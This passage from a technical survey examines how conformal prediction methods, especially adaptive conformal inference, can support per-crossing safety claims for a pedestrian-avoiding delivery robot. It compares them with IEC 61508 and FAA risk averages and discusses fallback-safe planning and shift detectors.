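A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the delivery robot, it would have to show that the robot is very unlikely to hurt anyone while it crosses. ACI's proof bounds the long-run share of misses, and a detector's proof bounds false alarms, but neither bounds the probability of harm in a particular crossing. The safety case therefore needs a *per-episode claim*, a bound on the probability that anything unsafe happens during one episode.

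### Demands, hours and missions

Safety engineers state risk per unit of exposure and choose the unit according to how a failure causes harm. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, distinguish safety systems by how often they have to act. A system that seldom has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve, can be broken for months without causing harm, so engineers ask how likely it is to be broken when it is needed. If a system acts all the time, its failure can lead directly to an accident, so engineers ask how often it fails per hour.

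Aviation also measures risk per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness argues that time exposed to risk relates better to people's lives than the number of flights. It starts from a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 potentially fatal failure conditions and divides the target equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion hours.

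Safety guarantees for robot planners often cover the whole mission. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) requires the robot to satisfy its safety constraint at every step from start to finish, with a probability the user chooses. For a pedestrian, the relevant mission is one crossing.

### Averages in industrial safety

Regulators and standards bodies do accept averages. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, each with a limit on the average rate of dangerous failures. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the limits:

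| Safety integrity level | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Average dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | below 0.01 | below 1 in a million |
| 3 | below 0.001 | below 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | below 0.0001 | below 1 in 100 million |

An average probability of failure on demand hides some variation. If engineers test a system periodically, the probability is lowest just after a test and highest just before the next. For a single component with a low, constant failure rate, it rises in almost a straight line, so its peak is only about twice the average. ACI's average miss rate puts no comparable limit on the worst case, since a 10% average can include a crossing in which every disc misses.

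The standard classifies all software failures as systematic, because the same input always produces the same failure. According to the chapter on the standard's modes of operation, statistics still have a place in software reliability, because the inputs may arrive at random. The same applies to a learned predictor, whose miss rate depends on the street as well as the software and so can change even when the software does not.

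### Average and specific risk in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also uses averages, but with added limits. Its rule for large aircraft, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people, to have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour.

The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this average as the predicted number of occurrences over the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by their total flying hours. Engineers normally start with a per-episode claim, the probability of an occurrence during one typical flight, and divide that probability by the length of the flight.

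Designers must also assume that any single component can fail during any one flight, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. If the robot's designers treated misses the same way, they would assume at least one miss in every crossing and show that no single miss could cause a collision.

The 2024 rule adds limits on what the FAA calls specific risk to address latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. Suppose a backup part has a one-in-a-million chance of being broken unnoticed, and the main part fails once in 1,000 flight hours. If the two failures are independent and cause a crash only together, the average risk is one in a billion per hour, which meets the target. But an aircraft with a broken backup faces a risk of one in 1,000 per hour, a million times the average.

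For catastrophic combinations of two failures like this one, the rule now requires manufacturers to show three things:

- Adding further protection is impractical.
- Once the latent failure is present, the remaining risk is no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour.
- The probability of the latent failure is at most one in 1,000.

The billion-hour average still applies, so a design cannot be at both numerical limits at once. The FAA's example of added protection is the third thrust reverser lock it required after the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004. With that lock, the same accident would take three failures instead of two.

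An unnoticed distribution shift resembles a latent failure. The robot keeps moving and its discs look normal, but it has lost much of its protection. An average over all crossings can hide this loss, because calm crossings offset the shifted ones. A limit on specific risk would apply to the shifted crossings alone.

The FAA treats jammed flight controls even more strictly. Manufacturers could rarely show that a jam was improbable enough, so the rule requires them to assume that one will happen and show that the aircraft can still land safely. The exception is a jam just before touchdown, when there may be too little time and height to recover, and manufacturers must instead reduce the risk as far as practical. Robot designers who cannot estimate the probability of a shift could likewise assume that one will happen, but they may also have too little time to recover when a pedestrian is already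 within braking distance.

### From a step to a crossing

If each of the robot's 200 discs has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability that a crossing has no misses is 0.9^200, or about one in 1.4 billion. If the misses cluster as tightly as possible, nine crossings in ten have none. A 10% chance of a miss per disc therefore means only that the chance of at least one miss in a crossing is between 10% and 100%.

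The *union bound* gives an upper limit on the probability of at least one miss in an episode, regardless of how misses cluster. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the limit for 200 steps is 200 times the miss probability per step.

| Miss probability per step | Union bound for one crossing | Actual probability if misses are independent |
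|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no useful limit | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | no useful limit | 86.6% |
| 0.001 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 1.98% |
| 0.00005 | 1% | 0.995% |

A designer can limit the chance of any miss in a 200-step crossing to 1% by keeping the miss probability at or below 0.01/200 = 0.00005 per step. This limit is almost exact if misses are independent, but stricter than necessary if they come in bursts. If misses came in runs of 20, a rate of 0.00005 per step would mean misses in only about one crossing in 2,000.

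### ACI at a safety-grade target

If a designer runs ACI with α = 0.00005 and keeps the step size at 0.005, a miss in the first crossing lowers the working level from 0.00005 to about −0.00495. Each covered step raises it by only 0.00000025, so the robot must issue infinite discs for about 19,800 steps, or 33 minutes, which is enough time for 99 crossings.

The robot would also need at least 19,999 calibration errors to get a finite disc at this target. With only 999, the disc would be infinite for the first 3,800 steps.

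Even with unlimited calibration data and no shift, the robot would stand still most of the time. Once the level has climbed back to zero, the miss probability at each step roughly equals the level, and the next miss comes after about 2,500 steps on average. But the target allows only one miss per 20,000 steps, so the discs are infinite for the remaining 17,500 steps, seven eighths of the total.

A smaller step size lets the robot move more, but it also permits more misses before ACI reacts. With γ = 0.000005, the robot could miss 11 times in a row before the disc became infinite. The direct threshold rule avoids infinite discs, but it allows 86 misses in one crossing if the threshold starts at 15 cm and grows by about 1 cm after each miss, with errors of up to a metre. Both rules adjust mainly in response to misses, and at this target there should be only one miss in every 100 crossings.

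Although ACI causes long halts, it guarantees a limit on the number of crossings with a miss, which cannot exceed the number of misses. With γ = 0.005 and a working level that carries over, at most 0.01N + 1.01 of the first N crossings can contain a miss, whatever the data. The long-run limit is therefore 1% of crossings.

Designers could get a similar guarantee with fewer halts by treating each crossing as one step of ACI. The score would be the largest error in the crossing, the target miss rate would be 1%, and ACI would update at the end of each crossing. With γ = 0.005 and plenty of calibration data, three crossings in a row could contain a miss before the disc became infinite, and at most 0.01N + 3 of the first N crossings could contain one.

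Both guarantees cover the share of misses over many crossings, and neither limits the probability of a miss in the next one. If misses occur only when a child runs into the road, the robot could meet the 1% target exactly and still miss every time this happens.

### Misses, accidents and runs that end early

Binny and Dixit's simulations showed that a miss can occur without a collision. If the robot always stays out of the prediction disc, a collision requires a miss, so a limit on misses also limits collisions, though this limit is often very conservative.

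A safety case can use a looser miss limit if it has separate evidence that misses seldom cause harm. At α = 0.1, a crossing has about 20 misses. The probability of an accident stays below 1% per crossing if each miss causes one with probability at most 0.01/20, or one in 2,000. That figure must also hold for misses in the middle of a burst, when the robot has been planning around wrong discs for a second or more, so a test that averages over isolated misses would not establish it.

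Level 1 of IEC 61508, the least demanding, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A robot that spent a full hour crossing would make 180 crossings, and a 1% limit would allow a miss in 1.8 of them. The robot would meet Level 1 only if at most one in 180,000 of the crossings with a miss ended in a dangerous failure. Most of the protection would have to come from other measures, such as a low speed, a soft bumper or an independent emergency brake.

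An accident can also end the run before the later covered steps that ACI's average relies on. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a 10% chance of a miss at every step, and any miss destroys the robot. They last ten steps on average, so together they make about 10,000 predictions and 1,000 misses. The fleet's coverage is about 90%, which meets the target, but every robot is destroyed. No robot violates ACI's bound either, because the bound allows 0.1T + 21 misses and each robot has only one.

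When a safety system is the last layer of protection, IEC 61508 bases the system's hourly failure rate on the probability that it fails at least once during the period. If other layers back it up, the standard uses the probability that it is out of action at a given moment. For a robot with no protection beyond its prediction sets, the equivalent calculation divides the probability of at least one dangerous miss during the crossing by the crossing's duration.

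### Calibrating on whole crossings

Conformal prediction can support a per-episode claim directly if the designer calibrates it on complete episodes. Lindemann and colleagues do this with the union bound:

1. They record many independent trajectories of the people or vehicles around the robot.
2. For each time step, they collect the prediction error at that step from every trajectory.
3. They set that step's radius with a target miss rate of δ/T, where δ is the limit for the mission and T is the number of steps.
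4. The robot plans a path that stays outside every disc, with the required safety distance added.

With probability at least 1−δ, every disc contains the actual position. When they all do, the robot keeps its safety distance throughout, because the actual position can be at most one disc radius closer than the predicted one.

For the delivery robot with a 1% limit, δ/T is 0.00005, so a finite radius requires 19,999 recorded crossings, or 111 hours of data. The 20,000 errors from 100 crossings can't replace them, because errors within a crossing tend to rise and fall together and the argument relies on the crossings being exchangeable.

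Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid the union bound by scoring each trajectory by its largest error, since a radius that covers the largest error covers all the others. With this score, only 99 recorded crossings, about 33 minutes of data, are needed for a finite radius at a 1% limit. A burst of 20 misses also counts as one bad crossing, not 20. If errors were independent from step to step, the radius would in principle be almost the same as under the union bound, so the main saving would be in data.

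When the robot plans the whole crossing at the start, a single radius large enough for the last second is far too large for the first, because predictions get worse further ahead. Binny and Dixit compute a separate radius for each lead time, from the largest error at that lead time anywhere in the trajectory. Their guarantee applies to each lead time separately, so a claim about all of them together would need the union bound again.

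An unlucky calibration is as much of a risk with whole crossings as with single steps. If the radius is the largest score from 99 crossings, there is a 37% chance (0.99^99) that the true probability of a miss in a new crossing is above 1%. With 299 crossings, that chance falls below 5%. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues obtain 95% confidence with a more general formula, which subtracts a safety margin from the target miss rate. In their car experiment, with 1,000 runs and a 10% limit, they set the radius to cover about 94% of runs. For a 1% limit, the same formula gives no usable radius with fewer than almost 15,000 crossings.

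Calibration alone cannot realistically support much stricter limits. If the robot had to meet level 1 of IEC 61508 through its prediction sets alone, at most one in 18 million crossings could contain a miss. Even the 99-crossing method would then need about 18 million recorded crossings, or 100,000 hours of data.

These guarantees also require a feasible plan. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that planning the entire mission at the start can be over-cautious or impossible because the later discs are so large, and they propose replanning at each step to reduce the problem. They also assume that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and that the robot's behaviour does not change that distribution. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively, but it fails when pedestrians react to the robot's plan.

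### Carrying the bound to a new policy

Predictions can fail to cover a whole episode even if the method recalibrates after every change of plan. In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' simulation of a car and a pedestrian, one method recalibrated this way, using 1,000 fresh runs each time. In the early rounds, the share of runs in which the pedestrian's whole path stayed inside the predicted tube fell to nearly zero, because each new tube radius came from behaviour under the previous plan. Coverage recovered only once the radius had stopped changing much.

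They solve this by adding an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction. Suppose a radius q covers 90% of runs under the current plan, and a new plan changes the car's control inputs by at most d at any step. This change can shift the pedestrian's path by at most βd, where β is a constant, so a radius of q + βd covers at least 90% of runs under the new plan. With this allowance, coverage stayed at its 90% target throughout the simulation.

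The difficulty is that the new plan depends on the new radius, so d is not known in advance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the plan changes smoothly with the radius, so that the allowance is at most κ times the change in radius. When q is smaller than the current radius r, and κ is below 1, the smallest radius that satisfies this bound is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In the quadcopter simulation, κ was 0.6, the initial radius was 8 metres and the first calibration gave 1.31 metres. The formula gives (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, so the radius shrank by about half instead of dropping to 1.31 metres. After five updates, it was about 1.02 metres.

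The first radius must be known to be safe before the updates begin. The proof that the radius eventually settles also requires κ to be below one third. The quadcopter simulation did not meet that condition, but its radius settled anyway. The safety guarantee does not depend on that condition, but it holds with only 95% confidence in each round. After 20 rounds, the union bound therefore gives no assurance that every radius was valid, so a long series of updates needs higher confidence in each round.

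*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to controllers that respond continuously to the system's state. One type uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is inside its safe region. The controller chooses inputs that keep this measure from falling too fast, and the designer adds a margin for errors in the system model.

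An artificial example shows that a margin calibrated under one controller can make a safe system unsafe under another. The new controller's model has the direction of control backwards, so an input that the model predicts will push the system away from danger pushes it towards danger. The calibration runs use a constant input that happens to keep every run in the safe region. But the model's errors in those runs are large, so calibration produces a large margin. With that margin, the new controller pushes hard in the direction its model predicts is safe, and every run leaves the safe region.

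Like the earlier method, the 2026 method adds an allowance for the change of controller, and it gives a probability of safety for a whole run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that adaptive conformal methods in control generally do not provide such a guarantee. The main weakness of the 2026 method is that its bound on the effect of a policy change grows exponentially with the length of the run. If each step can magnify a deviation by 1%, then 200 steps can magnify it sevenfold. At 5% per step, the factor is about 17,000, which would make the radius useless. Designers can instead estimate the constant that sets this growth from data, but this somewhat lowers the confidence of the guarantee.

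Binny and Dixit instead alternate between recalibrating and driving until the radius and the other vehicles' behaviour stop changing. They prove that this process converges if each change in the radius, through its effect on the other vehicles' behaviour, leads to a smaller change in the next radius. Their safety claim applies to the final controller, so designers would need to complete the earlier rounds in simulation or on a closed track.

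Neither approach covers a change unrelated to the robot, such as the first icy morning of winter. A safety case therefore also needs evidence that such changes are rare or that the robot will notice them in time. If an unnoticed shift affected at most one crossing in 1,000, and the robot's makers assumed a miss in every one of those, the limit on crossings with a miss would rise only from 1% to 1.1%. But the calibration would provide no limit for a pedestrian on the icy crossing.

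## The two approaches inside a controller

On the icy crossing, the pedestrian's safety depends on how the robot responds when its discs grow or its detector raises an alarm. Much of the research on this response uses *model predictive control* (MPC). At each time step, an MPC planner computes the best sequence of movements for a short period ahead, subject to constraints such as keeping clear of people. The robot carries out only the first movement, then observes the scene again and replans. If no sequence satisfies the constraints, the planning problem is *infeasible*, and the robot has no plan to follow.

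### ACI as a constraint on the plan

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, combined ACI with MPC for robots that move among people or other moving objects. At each step, their planner does the following:

1. It forecasts where each object will be at every step of the planning period.
2. It compares its earlier forecasts with the positions it now observes, and updates a separate working level for each lead time.
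3. It converts each level into a radius, using recent errors at that lead time.
4. It looks for a path that stays away from every forecast position by at least the required clearance plus the radius.

If an object is within the radius of its forecast position, a robot on such a path keeps the required clearance.

The second operation uses *lagged* scores, because the planner cannot yet check its newest forecasts. If the delivery robot plans one second ahead, then at step 100 it cannot check its forecast for step 110, but it can check the forecast for step 100 that it made at step 90. It uses such errors to set the radius for step 110. Dixit and colleagues note that this would be justified if the old and new errors were independent draws from one distribution. They accept that this condition does not hold for moving objects, but consider the old errors a good guide to the new ones.

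### Safe at every step or safe on average

Dixit and colleagues set out to keep the robot safe with probability at least 1−α at every time step. What they prove is weaker. Over T steps, the average probability of being safe is at least

1 − α − (α(1) + γ)/(Tγ),

which follows directly from ACI's long-run bound. For the delivery robot's crossing of 200 steps, this is 0.795, which is the earlier limit of 41 misses in another form.

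A follow-up, *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), explicitly adopts the weaker goal by defining safety as a long-run average, with a target of 95%. Its planner uses ACI's sets to build a *shield*, which blocks any action that could bring the robot too close to a pedestrian. In simulations with recorded movements of 35 to 200 pedestrians, the robot kept its distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time with the shield and 87.2% to 94.4% of the time without one.

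The results for single runs look worse. In the most crowded setting, the robot was safe 95.1% of the time, which met the planner's target for the average step. But its closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 0.25 grid cells, half the required buffer of 0.5. Given the spread Sheng and colleagues report around that average, the robot must have entered the buffer in at least 70% of runs.

Dixit and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the planning problem always has a solution. This is a strong assumption, because the theorem uses only the one-step forecasts, which for the delivery robot reach 0.1 seconds ahead. If a pedestrian steps out just in front of a robot that needs a second to brake, no movement in the next 0.1 seconds will keep the required clearance. The assumption excludes such cases, so the theorem does not show that the robot can brake in time. Guarantees for whole trajectories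 can depend on the same assumption. *When Environments Shift* proves one for a planner with robust prediction sets, assuming that a feasible plan exists at every step.

### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues' simulation of a drone dodging a frisbee gives some idea of how often the assumption fails. They ran 1,000 throws for each target miss rate. The drone replanned 20 times a second, looking half a second ahead. Its predictor used a linear model of the frisbee's nonlinear flight, so the size of the prediction errors kept changing. For ACI, the researchers used the version that runs several step sizes in parallel.

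They compared it with two other ways to estimate the uncertainty. One was the group's earlier method, a bootstrap, which resamples past data to estimate how far off the forecasts may be. The other was an extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that assumes normally distributed errors. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Target miss rate | Method | Planning problem solvable | Frisbee avoided, when solvable | Solvable and avoided |
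|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | ACI | 83.8% | 99.2% | 83.1% |
| 2.5% | Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 87.4% |
| 2.5% | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 5% | ACI | 80.9% | 100% | 80.9% |
| 5% | Bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% | 90.3% |
| 5% | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 97.6% |

The 99.2% and 100% for ACI leave out the runs where the planner found no solution, which are probably among the hardest. If those runs count as failures, ACI did worse than both alternatives at both targets. Its advantage was efficiency. At the 2.5% target, the drone made much smaller detours with ACI, and its closest distance to the frisbee averaged about half that with the Kalman filter and a fifth of that with the bootstrap.

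Dixit and colleagues attribute the infeasible problems to the sets growing or shrinking suddenly when the step size is too large. A smaller step size would slow recovery from a shift. They suggest two remedies for future work: a planner that provably always has a solution, and a backup controller that takes over when the planner has none.

### Adjusting the decision instead of the set

A prediction set grows after any miss, including a miss on a pedestrian who is far away and walking in the other direction. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by dropping the prediction set and adjusting the robot's caution directly. Their controller has one setting λ, where a lower value means more cautious decisions. After each step it observes a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the decision turned out, and updates the setting:

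λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss(t))

Here ε is the acceptable average loss. This is ACI's feedback rule again, with the loss of a decision in place of a miss.

ACI's proof works because an infinite set can never miss. A decision has no such automatic safe extreme, so Lekeufack and colleagues have to assume one. They call a controller *eventually safe* if there is a cautious setting that, when the controller stays at or below it for K steps, keeps the average loss over those steps within ε whatever happens. The average loss over t steps is then at most

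ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

In other words, the theorem needs a fallback, and the fallback must work against every possible behaviour of the people nearby.

K can be large. Suppose the delivery robot takes ten steps to stop, with a loss of up to 1 at each step and no loss once it has stopped. With ε = 0.1, the average loss may take 10/0.1 = 100 steps to fall to the target, so K is 100. Even if the robot starts at its safe setting, the bound on its average loss over one crossing is 0.1 + 100/200 = 0.6. With ε = 0.01, K rises to 1,000 and the bound is useless for a crossing.

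Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on an overhead video of a busy crossing on the Stanford campus, which a virtual robot had to cross. The setting controlled how much weight the planner gave to staying away from people, and the target was an average distance of at least two metres to the nearest person. For ACI, the target miss rate was 1%. The table shows some of the planners they compared.

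| Planner | Time to cross | Closest distance | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | yes |
| ACI, γ = 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.8 m | yes |
| Adjusted decisions, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | yes |
| Adjusted decisions, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | no |
| Always cautious | never crossed | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | no |

With a large enough step size, adjusting decisions was faster and safer than ACI. The guarantee on average distance cannot explain the difference in safety, because every planner met the two-metre target, including the one that ignored people and collided with them. Safety depended on how quickly the robot reacted when someone came close. The comparison also rests on a single scene.

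Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, applied the same idea to a control barrier function and tested it on the Stanford videos. They state that their method does not guarantee collision avoidance. In one scene, where the controller updated its setting every four video frames, the robot was in collision for 13 frames without adaptation, 6 with a step size of 0.1 and 2 with a step size of 1. Larger steps adapt faster, but steps above 1 made the control problem infeasible at some moments, so, as with the frisbee, the fastest adaptation was the most likely to leave the controller without an action.

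### Weighting misses by their severity

ACI makes the same correction whether a miss causes a near thing or a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". Their version replaces err(t) in the update with

err(t) × (1 + β × cost(t)),

where the cost is 0 if the system stayed within its safety limits and otherwise rises to 1 for the worst violation. With β = 0, the rule is ordinary ACI.

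For the delivery robot, β = 9 would make the worst miss count as ten ordinary ones. Each such miss would lower the working level by 0.005 × 9.9 = 0.0495, so three in a row would produce the largest disc, compared with 23 under ordinary ACI. The robot would then use that disc for nearly ten seconds while the level climbed back to zero.

Wu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps and the average cost is at most α/β, which would be about 0.011 for the robot. The proofs assume that prediction errors have a finite limit and that the controller always has a feasible action. Wu and colleagues say that in practice a recovery policy, such as emergency braking or hovering, supplies this action.

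They tested the method on four simulated control problems in which better task performance tempted the system to break its limits. At the same target, cost-aware ACI had fewer and less severe violations than ordinary ACI on all four. Some of their results for MountainCar, a standard test problem, show why this comparison can mislead:

| Method | Steps with a violation | Average cost | Task score (lower is better) |
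|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACI, α = 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware ACI, α = 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
| Ordinary ACI, α = 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |

Cost-aware ACI looks far better than ordinary ACI when both use α = 0.1, but ordinary ACI with α = 0.01 beat it on all three measures. At least on this problem, much of the improvement may come from greater caution overall, which a designer could also get by lowering α. Faster recovery is a better argument for weighting. In an example with changing dynamics, ordinary ACI violated the limits ten times before it recovered, while the cost-aware version did so once.

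### Keeping a way out within reach

A controller that relies on an alarm needs a fallback that still works when the alarm goes off. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands when its camera system fails. If the failure happens above a busy road, an immediate landing creates a new danger.

Their method starts from a *recovery set*, a set of states in which the system can remain safe without the learned component. For the drone, this could be any state in which it has landed somewhere other than the road. The recovery policy there is simply to leave the motors off. At each step, the planner then computes two plans:

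- The normal plan pursues the task and uses the camera's estimates.
- The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps and uses only sensors that remain reliable, such as those for speed and orientation.

Both plans must begin with the same movement, so the drone can then continue normally or, if an alarm sounds, follow the rest of the fallback plan. The planner allows for every wind disturbance up to a known limit and every camera error up to a chosen tolerance. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a solution at the first step, it will keep finding one until the alarm, as long as no camera error exceeds the tolerance before then. Dixit and colleagues had to assume this property.

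In a simulated road crossing, the drone first kept a landing place on the near side within reach. It slowed at the road and crossed only once it had found a path from which it could land on the far side. A drone that planned its fallback only after the camera failed had to land on the road. These simulations used a perfect detector, so they tested only the planning.

A larger tolerance for camera errors makes the normal plan more cautious because the plan has to allow for larger errors, but a smaller tolerance makes the system switch to its fallback more often.

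### Calibrating the alarm on whole trajectories

The betting detectors limit false alarms but do not guarantee that they will catch a dangerous shift. Sinha and colleagues instead limit the chance that the detector stays silent when the camera system fails, and measure the false-alarm rate only by experiment.

Their detector monitors an *anomaly score*, a number that should be high when an image looks unlike the training data. To set the alarm threshold, they record complete trajectories with the true positions. From each trajectory where the camera error exceeds the tolerance, they take the anomaly score at the first step where it does. Each trajectory contributes at most one score, so dependence between neighbouring steps does not invalidate the threshold.

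With 99 such scores and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the alarm sounds when the anomaly score exceeds the tenth lowest. The score at the first failure of a new trajectory falls below that threshold with probability 10/100, by the rank argument behind split conformal prediction. An earlier alarm does not weaken the guarantee, because the fallback is still available.

Sinha and colleagues then combine the detector with the planner. If a feasible plan exists at the start and the detector has not already raised an alarm, the system stays within its safety limits for the whole trajectory with probability at least

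1 − δ − 1/(n+1) − D,

where δ is the tolerated failure rate and n is the number of recorded failures. The term D measures how far the conditions at the first failure have changed since calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a per-episode claim of the kind a safety case needs.

The guarantee requires accurate fallback sensors, disturbances that stay within their known limits, a good model of how the system moves, and a recovery set. D is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the designers collect the calibration data by running the same planner with a supervisor that knows the true positions. The camera's training data can come from different conditions, so the method handles a shift that the designers expect and can sample. If they have never recorded the new conditions, such as the first icy morning, D is unknown and could be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

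It can also be hard to record enough failures. A useful detector with a 1% limit needs at least 100 of them (n ≥ 100). If the delivery robot's camera failed in one crossing in 1,000, the designers would need about 100,000 crossings to collect that many. They can relax the limit if they have separate evidence that failures are this rare, because a missed alarm matters only when there is a failure. A detector that missed one failure in ten would leave the robot unprotected in one crossing in 10,000.

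### An aircraft on a runway

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system on an aircraft taxiing in a photorealistic flight simulator. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They had trained it on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, but the test conditions included other times of day, rain and snow. The aircraft had to stay within six metres of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a halt.

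The detector was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 others. The share of camera failures it missed stayed within the theoretical limit at every setting. The false-alarm rate was close to zero for limits as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the aircraft stopped, it would otherwise have left the runway.

By the same count, up to one stop in five was unnecessary. An unnecessary stop during a taxi run is probably only a nuisance, but the method also has no way to resume normal operation after an alarm, a problem Sinha and colleagues leave for future work. The test conditions also matched the calibration conditions, so the experiment does not show how the detector would handle weather missing from both.

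### What a planner does with an infinite set

ACI also eventually needs a fallback, because a planner that must stay outside an infinite disc has no feasible action. Even standing still would break the constraint, but the robot has to do something for the next 0.1 seconds.

One option is to soften the constraint. In *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), the planner for a robot balanced on a ball can break its safety margins at a high penalty. If the solver still fails, the robot follows its previous plan. This always produces an action, but the action may be unsafe.

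*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also softens the constraint, then checks the resulting plan against the full margins before the robot acts on it. If the plan fails, the controller checks a list of alternatives such as holding still, slowing down or braking while turning. If all of them fail, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. The paper bounds the average rate of safety violations by the sum of the target miss rate, a term that shrinks over time, the share of steps with no certified action, and the share of steps with a pedestrian the robot had lost track of.

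This accounting is more realistic than assuming that some action always passes the check, and it shows how easily the guarantee can stop being informative. If the delivery robot's camera fails and every finite disc misses, about nine discs in ten are infinite. No action can pass the check against an infinite disc, so the third term is 90%. Adding the 10% target brings the bound to 100%.

A third option is to treat the infinite set as an alarm. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use ACI to decide when a system should switch from its normal policy to a safer one, and an infinite margin always triggers the switch. They call the result a "soft safety guarantee" because it limits only the long-run share of wrong safety estimates. They do not certify the safer policy, which comes from the same learned model as the estimates,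 so the same shift may make both unreliable.

Fallback-Safe MPC also needs a rule for infeasible problems, because its assumptions about the recovery set did not strictly hold in the runway simulation. Sinha and colleagues made infeasibility a second trigger for the fallback, although they did not observe any. When it occurs, their planner can use the fallback plan from the previous step, but an ACI planner generally has no such plan.

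### Putting a cap on the set

A designer can keep the robot moving by capping the radius. This preserves ACI's guarantee only if no error can exceed the cap, because the capped disc then always contains the pedestrian, just as an infinite one would. Dixit and colleagues justify their cap by the physical limit on how much an obstacle can accelerate in one time step.

Suppose nobody near the delivery robot moves faster than five metres per second. In 0.1 seconds, a person can travel at most half a metre. If the forecast also lies within half a metre of the person's current position, it can be off by at most one metre, so a one-metre cap is safe. The robot can often plan around a disc of that radius. But it needs a second to brake, and over one second the same calculation gives a cap of ten metres, which would block most streets. The one-metre cap also fails if the camera has lost the person,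 because it depends on knowing where they are now.

A lower cap voids ACI's guarantee. As a compromise, *When World Models Lie* (2026) calibrates the cap on whole trajectories and raises the bound on the miss rate to allow for errors above the cap.

Even with a true physical cap, the miss rate can exceed its target if the designer also stops the working level from falling below zero, as Dixit and colleagues do in practice. Suppose every disc below the cap misses. Under ordinary ACI, a miss when the level is near zero pushes it well below zero, and about nine covered steps follow. With a floor at zero, a miss at a level of 0.001 lowers the level only to 0. Two covered steps then bring it back to 0.001, and the robot misses again. For a robot with 999 calibration errors, the long-run miss rate would be one in three instead of one in ten. The designer can avoid this by capping the radius but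 letting the level go negative.

### When stopping is dangerous

Braking was not always safe in Lekeufack and colleagues' simulation. When ACI's sets became so large that the robot had to stand still, pedestrians sometimes ran into it. The pedestrians came from a recording and could not react to the virtual robot, so real people would probably have avoided most of these collisions. But a cyclist or driver close behind a braking robot might not be able to avoid hitting it.

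If stopping can cause harm, every false alarm adds risk. A CUSUM detector with a threshold of 1,000 could halt the delivery robot needlessly in nearly one crossing in five. If one in 500 of these halts led to an accident, false alarms alone would cause an accident about once in 2,500 crossings.

Adapting is most useful when the shift is small and stopping is risky. If the robot's miss rate rises from 10% to 15%, the detector eventually halts the robot, even though ACI might have solved the problem early on with slightly larger discs. Adjusting decisions directly can be even less disruptive, since the robot can slow down or give people more room without treating the whole street as blocked. Some systems also have no quick way to stop, such as an aircraft whose controls jam, which has to keep flying until it can land.

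This argument holds only if larger discs reduce the misses and the misses that occur in the meantime are mostly harmless. After a camera failure, ACI would only make the robot stop and start, perhaps in the middle of the road.

Choosing the recovery set carefully, as Fallback-Safe MPC suggests, is a better answer to the danger of stopping. For the delivery robot, the recovery set could be the pavement on either side instead of any place where it can halt. The robot would then enter the road only if it could reach one of the kerbs without its learned predictor. It would cross more slowly and sometimes have to wait, as the drone did. Leaving the road could still be as dangerous as stopping on it unless the robot had some other way to avoid people, such as a simple range sensor that stops it just short of anything in its path.

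## Methods that adapt to mild shift and stop on severe shift

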